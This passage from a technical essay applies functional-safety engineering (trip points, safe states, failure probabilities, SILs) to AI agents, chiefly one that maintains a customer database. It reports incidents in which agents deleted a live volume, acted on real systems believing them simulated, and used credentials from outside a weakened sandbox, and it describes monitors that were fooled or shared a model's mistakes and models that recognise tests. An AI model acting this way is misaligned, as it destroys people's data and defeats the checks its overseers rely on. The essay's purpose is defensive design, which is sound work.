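An exact count can still measure the wrong thing, like the firewater alarm that measured pressure when its designers cared about water. The PocketOS agent told the cloud provider to delete the volume rather than telling the database to delete customers, so a counter inside the database would have read zero. An agent that replaced every email address with a test value would also delete no records. The specifier therefore needs a separate count of overwritten entries and a rule that trips on any command to delete a volume or backup.

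The agent's own view of its surroundings is the worst variable in the table. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which models acted on a false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

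This resembles a shared temperature sensor, where one fault both causes the demand and hides it. A second AI doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. For the database, the company can read from the network address whether the connection is to live data, so nobody needs to estimate it.

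SaaStr, Lemkin's company, explains that Replit's apps used to have one database for both testing and live customers. Replit says the agent now works in a development database and can read the live one only through a copy it cannot change.

Estimates are still useful for harm that nobody can count, such as a plausible but wrong correction to one customer's address. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action would violate a safety specification. Several explanations may fit the available data but predict very different outcomes, so the guardrail looks for one that is both plausible and pessimistic. It rejects the action if that explanation predicts too high a probability of harm.

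Suppose the guardrail assigns a 95% probability to "this is a test copy", in which case a deletion has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. It assigns 5% to "this is the live database", where the chance is 90%. The average is:

*0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 4.6%*

With a limit of 10%, a guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion, while one that used the pessimistic explanation would estimate a 90% chance of harm and block it.

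The result depends on which explanations count as plausible. When Anthropic interrupted a replay and asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, it gave 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. A guardrail that ignored explanations below 2% would then stop considering that the database might be live, just as the agent was going ahead. Bengio and colleagues would calculate the probabilities from data instead of asking the agent. This avoids the problem, but they leave practical guardrails of this kind as an open question.

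An estimate can also be wrong despite high confidence. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, attached a monitor to a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule for timely responses has the same form as the reactor's. For the trial, they required the detector to report each nearby pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. The detector failed in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In the other two, the detector classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The monitor worked as specified, but the specification had no rule for such misclassifications.

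For the database, the specifier should rely mainly on the exact variables. The specifier can add an estimate as a further reason to hold a command, but should never use it to allow a command that an exact rule would block.

### Rule languages for agents

In *AgentSpec* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and Sun describe a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has three main fields, which correspond well to parts of a safety requirements specification (SRS):

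| AgentSpec field | Entry for the database agent | SRS field |
|---|---|---|
| trigger | the agent is about to run a database or cloud command | when the function has to check |
| check | the command would bring deletions to 1,000, or delete a volume or backup | trip point |
| enforce | hold the command and ask the engineer | output action and reset |

An engineer can dispute a rule like this much more easily than an instruction to the agent such as "be careful with production data". But the three fields leave out the hazardous event and the safe state. A reviewer needs to know the hazardous event to tell whether 1,000 is a sensible number, and if the specification doesn't define a safe state, nobody has to think about what the agent leaves behind when it stops.

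Where the rule runs matters as much as its wording. AgentSpec intercepts actions inside the software that runs the agent. The PocketOS agent sent an ordinary web request, so a rule attached to a tool called "delete volume" would not have triggered. The database and the cloud provider receive every command, whatever its route, so they are better places for the final check.

A later system from the same group, *Pro2Guard*, learns from past runs how an agent tends to move from one situation to the next. It intervenes when the estimated probability of reaching an unsafe situation gets too high. This could warn an engineer several steps before the deletion. Like the reactor's cooling-flow alarm, it should supplement the trip and not replace it, here because the probability it monitors is an estimate.

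### Block the command or delay its effect

The reactor's chemistry determines how long engineers have to respond. In a database, the designers can largely choose that time themselves.

| Arrangement | Time before the loss is permanent | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Railway's programming interface until April 2026 | none | nothing can help except another copy |
| the same interface since then | 48 hours | someone notices and cancels the deletion |
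| removal of a live database at Replit | 7 days | someone contacts Replit's support staff |
| approval before the command takes effect | no limit | an engineer decides |

Railway's delay replaced a dangerous exception for deletions made through the programming interface. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee confirmed that this deletion, also made through the programming interface, was permanent. If Railway had treated that loss as a demand to investigate, it could have closed the gap before the PocketOS deletion. Abdelwahab shows the new procedure, which by default schedules the deletion for later. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway is also reassessing the permissions its tokens give.

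The 48-hour delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the deletion becomes permanent at six on Sunday evening, before the staff return. A seven-day delay covers a weekend and most public holidays. The delay also has to cover the time it takes to cancel. If staff need four hours to reach the provider and cancel the deletion, they have to notice it within 44 hours.

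People notice an empty database quickly because the website stops working, but small losses can go unnoticed for months. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise, downloaded users' data and deleted a user account. Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July 2026, at least 12 weeks after the earliest, which happened in April. It found the fourth, from January, in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed anything. No realistic delay would have saved the deleted account, so small deletions need backups that the company keeps for months.

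Even fast detection can come too late. The package registry's own security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

Blocking a command before it takes effect avoids all these deadlines. It also makes human review practical, provided the function selects which commands people review. Suppose the agent performs 10,000 tasks a year, with 20 commands in each. An engineer who spends 15 seconds on each command would need about 830 hours a year, and after the first thousand harmless commands would probably approve the rest without reading them. If only five harmful and 100 harmless commands a year reach the trip point, the engineer can spend ten minutes on each command and need less than 18 hours a year.

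Replit's current procedure for structural changes to the live database is roughly to flag changes that could remove data, let the user test the app on a migrated copy, and make the changes only after the user approves. An engineer may approve the wrong command, so the company can combine blocking with a delay that gives everyone else a chance to notice the mistake.

### What the agent leaves behind when it stops

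Suppose the agent is moving customers' addresses into a new table. This is a migration, a change to the structure of a database that already contains data. The function trips after the agent has moved 30,000 of the 50,000 addresses and deleted their old entries. If the company only revokes the agent's access, the addresses stay split between the two tables, and the website may fail for every customer whose address isn't in the table it checks.

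Restoring an earlier copy causes a different loss. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation as warning that a rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including people's own edits and database changes. If the example company's customers create 40 records an hour, a four-hour rollback loses 160 new records, which is below its limit of 2,000. A 51-hour rollback would lose 2,040 and so cause the hazardous event itself, unless someone saved the new records first.

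A better design makes every stopping point safe. The agent copies the addresses into the new table but leaves the old ones in place, and the website keeps using the old table until an engineer has checked the new one. If the function stops the agent after 30,000 addresses, customers notice nothing, and nobody has to act. The database then has a passive safe state because of how the engineers planned the migration, not because of the function.

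The entry for the safe state could be:

- The agent has no working credential that allows changes.
- No deletion is waiting to become permanent.
- The website can read and save a complete record for every customer.
- A restored backup contains every record that existed when the function tripped.

The second line is easy to forget. If the agent scheduled a deletion before it lost access, the 48-hour countdown continues after the agent stops, so someone has to cancel the deletion. The fourth line needs a test, because a backup that nobody has restored may be unusable.

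Yang and Wang also describe a fail-degraded response, in which the system continues with reduced abilities instead of stopping or switching to a back-up. This suits the database agent well because it could keep reading data and proposing changes while an engineer decides whether to restore its write access.

Two incidents with driverless taxis in San Francisco show what can happen when the fallback doesn't fit the situation. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is often the right way to clear the road after a collision, but the safe state here was to remain stopped.

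On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of the city, and stationary Waymo taxis blocked junctions. The taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but Waymo explained afterwards that they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many taxis did this at once that the replies took too long. Waiting is probably safe for a single taxi on a quiet street but not for many at the same time, just as vessels that each vent safely can together overload the flare. A company with 50 database agents should check whether its engineers could handle 50 held commands on the same morning.

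The EU AI Act also refers to a safe state. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this requirement to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for most of them. An agent that maintains a customer database would usually fall outside the high-risk category, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

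Article 14 rightly requires a safe state, but it doesn't define that state for any particular system. A stop button that only cut off the database agent could leave the migration half finished. Someone still has to write down the four lines above, or their equivalent.

### Dangerous knowledge

The database is an easier case because records can be counted and copies can undo the harm. For a public AI assistant, the hazardous event might be that its answers help someone build a biological weapon.

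| Field | Possible entry | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | someone uses an answer to cause mass casualties | yes, but it may happen years later |
| Demand | a request whose answer would give real help | in words only; nobody knows the rate |
| Trip variable | a classifier's estimate of how dangerous the answer is | only with an estimate |
| Trip point | a score chosen from test results | no limit to work back from |
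| Output action | withhold the answer | yes |
| Response time | before the user can read the text | yes |
| Safe state after release | none | no |

This case has no direct measure like the number of deleted records, because the danger of a paragraph depends on who reads it and what they already know. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask the same question, and an attacker could spread the request over ten conversations, each harmless by itself. The specifier has to estimate the danger, and can't check the estimate against outcomes the way Yang and Wang counted missed pedestrians, because the outcomes are extremely rare and may never be traced to an answer.

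The demand field is also hard to fill because the people who create these demands are trying to defeat the function, and they learn from each attempt. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A demand rate measured in testing would be a poor estimate of the rate in the first week of public use.

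Dalrymple and colleagues also note that harm can sometimes be defined in a particular context. A developer could list specific laboratory procedures and block any answer that contains one of them. This would give the function something closer to an exact variable, and a reviewer with the right expertise could check the list. The function would still miss any procedure left off the list, and it might miss a listed procedure described in different words.

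The response time is strict because many assistants display text as they generate it. The function has to judge each part before the user sees it, or hold back the whole answer until it has finished checking. A 48-hour delay would make the assistant useless. A rollback is impossible because the developer can close the user's account to prevent further answers, but the user still has the ones already given.

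## Fill in the reliability requirements for an AI system

The database agent's sheet still needs a target failure probability, evidence for it, and a limit on false alarms. Suppose the company tolerates the loss of more than 2,000 records once in 40 years, or 0.025 times a year. The agent submits about five harmful commands a year, so the function that holds them may fail on at most this share of demands:

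*0.025 / 5 = 5 × 10⁻³*

This is also the reactor's target, but the company can't justify it the same way if part of the system is learned, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

| Learned part | Example | What is hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| the protected system | the agent, with an exact rule that counts deletions | how often demands arise |
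| the protective function | a camera system that warns pilots of No Entry signs | how often it misses a demand |
| both | the agent, with a second model that judges its commands | both rates, and whether they are independent |

### Demands are not failures

Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Claude Mythos 5. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and Anthropic had deliberately weakened this one.

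The 3.1% is the share of scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 created a demand. Someone who knows the SIL table could mistake it for a probability of failure on demand (PFD) in the SIL 1 band. If a full-strength sandbox failed to stop one attempt in 200 (a PFD of 0.005), Mythos 5.2 would get out in 0.031 × 0.005, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, of the scenarios. With the same sandbox, Mythos 5 would get out in about 2 × 10⁻³ of them.

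The company can't use 3.1% as its own demand rate either, because few of its agent's ordinary tasks resemble a test in a weakened sandbox. It has to count harmful commands in its logs. Even if it finds none in a year, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average is below about three a year.

If the company can't justify any demand rate, it could assume the worst case, which is a harmful command in every one of the agent's 10,000 tasks a year. The function could then fail on at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ of demands. A backup that the agent can't reach, and that fails to restore once in 100 attempts, would raise this limit to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

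For a learned function, the specifier should state the target per demand, however often demands come. At five demands a year, the function is in high demand mode, for which the standards also give an hourly failure frequency. The tolerable 0.025 losses a year are about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is only SIL 1, whereas 5 × 10⁻³ per demand is SIL 2. The hourly measure suits a valve, which stays broken until someone repairs it. A model that misjudges one command in 200 isn't broken between errors, and it can fail on each new demand.

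### A failure probability without wear

The reactor's PFD came from how often sensors and valves break, but a trained model doesn't wear out. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods designed for random hardware failures, such as fault trees, are unsuitable for AI systems because AI systems fail systematically. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and thinks that trying to do so does little to uncover the design mistakes that cause software to fail. Taken to its conclusion, this argument would mean that the specification of a learned function could include a SIL's rules for careful engineering but not a failure probability.

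There is a way to keep the number. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, whether right or wrong. The inputs are what varies. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure as the combined probability of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

*P(failure) = Σ P(x), over every input x that the model gets wrong*

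Defined this way, the probability depends on the inputs as well as the model. Suppose the second model, the monitor, catches every openly destructive command but misses 10% of those in long scripts. If 1% of harmful commands are in long scripts, its PFD is 0.1%. If the company then switches to an agent that puts half of its harmful commands in long scripts, the same monitor's PFD becomes 5%, ten times the target.

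Khlaaf and Pai both want developers to describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Pai's definition also requires the probability of each input in that domain. The company can estimate these probabilities for an agent that maintains one database. Khlaaf says that general-purpose models have so many uses that they lack a defined domain, which has made their risk intractable to evaluate.

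### From a hazard rate to a single image

Aviation engineers have traditionally set target failure probabilities for hardware and relied on rigorous working methods for software instead. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components as well, and shows how to derive one for the camera system that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs.

Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also watching for the signs. Aviation guidance allows up to 10⁻³ failures of that severity per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to allot the learned component 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. An aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, so the assessment halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is in effect a limit per sign.

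The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the component confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them. Pai's method converts the limit for the component into a required number of detections and a permitted miss rate per image. For example, suppose the component needs seven detections. If the misses were independent, the network could miss 8% of images, because only 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ of signs would then have six or more misses.

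Accuracy is measured per decision and a hazard rate per hour, so nobody can compare the two without knowing how many decisions the function makes and how it combines them. This weakens an argument in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom, that typical accuracy targets for models, 80–99%, fall short of the hazard rates that SILs require. The paper also reports that railways don't currently use AI in safety-critical functions.

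The weakest assumption behind the 8% figure is that errors in the 12 images are independent. The system has to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. At top taxiing speed, the pilot needs about 66 of those metres to react and brake, which leaves 1.2 seconds for all 12 images, so fog or a dirty lens would affect every one. If one sign in 1,000 is unreadable in all 12 images, the system misses at least 10⁻³ of signs, five times the limit, however well the network reads the others.

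### What failure-free tests can show

The database company could send harmful test commands to its protective function and count how many get through. A function with failure probability *p* passes *n* independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is no higher than *p*, the company needs enough demands to bring that probability down to 5%:

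*n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p*

| Target PFD | Failure-free demands needed | Time at five real demands a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 598 | 120 years |
| 10⁻³ | about 3,000 | 600 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 300,000 | 60,000 years |

Waiting for 598 real demands would take too long, but a computer can simulate them in an afternoon. If the function fails once, the number of demands needed rises to about 950. Even a function with a PFD of 10⁻³, five times better than required, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 598 demands.

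The confidence level is easy to overlook. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, it probably fails less than once per million miles. That claim has only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles.

The formula also assumes that the demands are independent and represent real use, and that the system stays the same. For example, sending 598 slight variations of one command tests little more than that command.

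Representative demands are harder to obtain. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an unaltered reprint of the technical report *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, calls similarity between test and production data a key assumption of statistical evaluation. It also recommends testing rare but severe events more often than they occur. Testers then have to weight the results by how often each kind of event occurs in production. For example, if half of the test commands were in scripts, the monitor described above would miss 5% of the test commands, and the company would have to correct for the mix to get the true miss rate of 0.1%.

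Keeping the system the same means not retraining it. According to TR 5469, training data added to reduce one risk can also affect how the model handles others. After a repair, the company therefore has to repeat all 598 demands, not just the one that failed. It also has to repeat them all when a supplier replaces the model.

A test is also less reliable if the model suspects it is being tested, because the model may behave differently in use even when the commands are identical. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

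Suppose a monitor catches every harmful command when it recognises a test, and otherwise misses 5%. If it recognises 95% of tests, it misses only 0.25% of the test commands, which is half the permitted share, and has a 22% chance of passing all 598 tests. It still misses 5% in use. More tests of the same kind would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure. An agent that recognises tests would also make the demand rate look too low. An exact rule avoids the problem for the PFD because it counts test deletions and real deletions the same way.

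### Testing the parts separately

Designers can reduce the number of tests by examining each component. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. The paper uses the term "Approval Trap" for building a car first and then trying to prove it safe by road testing alone.

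In a simplified example, a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with a laser, look for pedestrians. The car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues allow for the small sample by estimating the miss probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about:

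*(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵*

Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 failure-free stops to give the same estimate, and about 270,000 to establish it with 95% confidence. But if two sensors failed together in one encounter in 1,000, the car would miss about 90 times as many pedestrians as calculated, and there would be a 37% chance that the 1,000 encounters included no such failure. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this first calculation, and their framework handles dependent performance in a separate step.

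Two language models are more likely to share a mistake than a camera and a radar are. Anthropic's monitors, for example, would have shared Mythos 5's mistake about its surroundings. If the company's monitor shared the agent's mistake in 10% of harmful commands, its PFD would be at least 10%, even if it caught all 598 commands that people wrote for the test. The test set should therefore include commands that agents submitted. If the monitor reads the agents' reasoning, the test set should include the reasoning behind those commands too.

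### Prove a bound instead

Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that conditions will change after testing, since powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. So they want a proof or a bound relative to a world model rather than rely on testing. If neither is possible, they would accept an estimate of the bound that improves with more computation. The specification would include society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation.

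Each of these guarantees is relative to the world model, so an error in the model adds to the total. Let ε be the proved bound per demand, δ the probability that the model omits something important, and *h* the probability of harm per demand if it does. Then:

*P(harm) ≤ ε + δh*

Suppose the company proves a bound of 10⁻⁶ on the probability that the function protecting its database fails. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the world model omits a route to the data, such as the programming interface in the PocketOS case, and that the agent would use that route for 20% of its harmful commands. The total probability of failure is then 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.01, which is twice the target. Lowering the proven bound to 10⁻⁹ would make no noticeable difference to this total.

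That average also combines two very different situations. The company loses its records once in 200,000 years if the route doesn't exist, and about once a year if it does.

A cautious world model would help here, and Dalrymple and colleagues also allow several models at once. For example, the database company could assume that any credential the agent can read gives it full control of the account. That assumption would have covered the PocketOS deletion, and engineers can check it more easily than they can check whether 598 test commands are representative of next year's commands.

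Proofs work better for an exact rule than for a learned monitor. Proving that a monitor catches harmful commands requires a mathematical definition of a harmful command. If a computer could check that definition quickly, the company could use it as the rule and wouldn't need the monitor.

### How the standards classify AI

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to whether engineers have methods for showing that it is safe enough. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same classes to define its scope:

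| Class | Meaning in TR 5469 | Draft general part of IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| I | engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards | applies |
| II | existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap | applies together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently | does not list it as covered |

One product can contain components of several classes. TR 5469 puts the ordinary software libraries under a neural network in Class I, but the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III. The 2025 IEC draft also allows SILs for the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore correctly describe a computer as suitable for SIL 3 even if nobody had assessed the network running on it. The draft software part mentions Class III alongside the other two classes in its scope, but doesn't make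 clear whether the standard applies to it.

The additional requirements for Class II are unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* began as a single specification, TS 22440, but on 6 May 2024 the committee deleted that project and ISO/IEC registered a new Part 1 for the requirements. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect an AI system in its entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*.

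TR 5469 treats these two cases differently by also assigning a usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | part of the safety function | the monitor that judges the agent's commands |
| B | used only to develop the safety function | a model that writes the code for the deletion count |
| C | indirect influence on the safety function | the agent, whose behaviour changes the demand rate |
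| D | no influence, because of sufficient separation | a model confined to a sandbox |

At levels A to C, the classification covers only models that don't learn during use, and it offers no suitable methods for Class III. At Level D, existing standards are enough for any class, but only while the separation works, so a model that gets out of its sandbox is no longer at Level D.

If the agent's language model is in Class III, the company has no recognised way to claim that harmful commands are rare. It would have to base its case on the exact rule and the separate backup, and assume a very high demand rate. That assumption may be too pessimistic about the agent, but it avoids relying on an estimate that a change of model could invalidate.

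### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023 as part of its voluntary safety commitments. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues call the levels a type of SIL framework, but add that they are loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels. In the 2023 version, a Level 1 model poses no meaningful catastrophic risk. A Level 2 model shows early signs of dangerous capabilities. For example, it may give instructions for biological weapons, but the instructions are not useful in practice. A Level 3 model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or has some ability to act autonomously.

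| | Safety integrity level | AI Safety Level |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | one safety function | a whole AI model |
| Grades | how rarely the function may fail | how dangerous the model's capabilities are, and which precautions they call for |
| Failure probability | a tenfold range for each level | none |

In both schemes, a higher level calls for stricter precautions, but models at the same AI Safety Level can have safeguards that differ in reliability. Suppose two developers each have a Level 3 model with a filter for dangerous requests. If one filter misses one request in 100 and the other misses one in 10,000, their failure probabilities differ by two SILs. In a safety requirements specification, an AI Safety Level would help with the hazard field because it indicates how severe the consequences could be, but the specifier would still have to fill in the demand rate and the target PFD.

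### Limit the false alarms

A monitor makes a spurious trip when it stops a harmless action. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the monitor wrongly stops only 0.4% of the harmless ones. That is still about 4,000 harmless actions, so even if the monitor also stops all 10 dangerous ones, only about one stopped action in 400 is dangerous.

The database agent submits 200,000 commands a year, so the same monitor would hold about 800 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 133 hours, compared with less than 18 hours for everything the exact rule holds. If so many false alarms lead the engineer to approve one in 20 harmful commands without reading them, the protection fails on at least 5% of demands, however well the monitor detects harmful commands. A false alarm can also create a demand if the agent responds by looking for another way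 to complete its task.

Adding a second monitor involves the same trade-off as voting between sensors. If each monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions and they make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Arrangement | Sound actions stopped per million | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| one monitor | 4,000 | 5% |
| two monitors, both must object | 16 | 9.8% |
| two monitors, either can object | 8,000 | 0.25% |

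Similar models will share some mistakes. If the two monitors share a tenth of their mistakes, stopping an action only when both object would stop about 410 sound actions instead of 16. Stopping an action when either objects would miss about 0.7% of dangerous actions, which is above the company's 0.5% target.

Making an exact rule stricter can also make the system less useful. TR 5469 warns that if simple limits on a learned component are too tight, the component merely mimics the limiter and using it no longer has any benefit. An agent that needed approval for every deletion would save the company little work.

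For the database, a reasonable entry would be "at most 200 harmless commands held a year, for any reason". The exact rule already holds about 100, so a monitor could add no more than 100, or 0.05% of all commands. Staff could check this limit quickly, because a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce about 15 false alarms in the first week. Confirming the failure target from real demands would take more than a century.

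If an alarm required both monitors to flag a command, they would add about 80 false alarms a year, which is within the limit, but they would miss more than 9% of harmful commands. The company should therefore rely on the exact rule to meet its failure target and use the monitors only for harm that the rule can't count.
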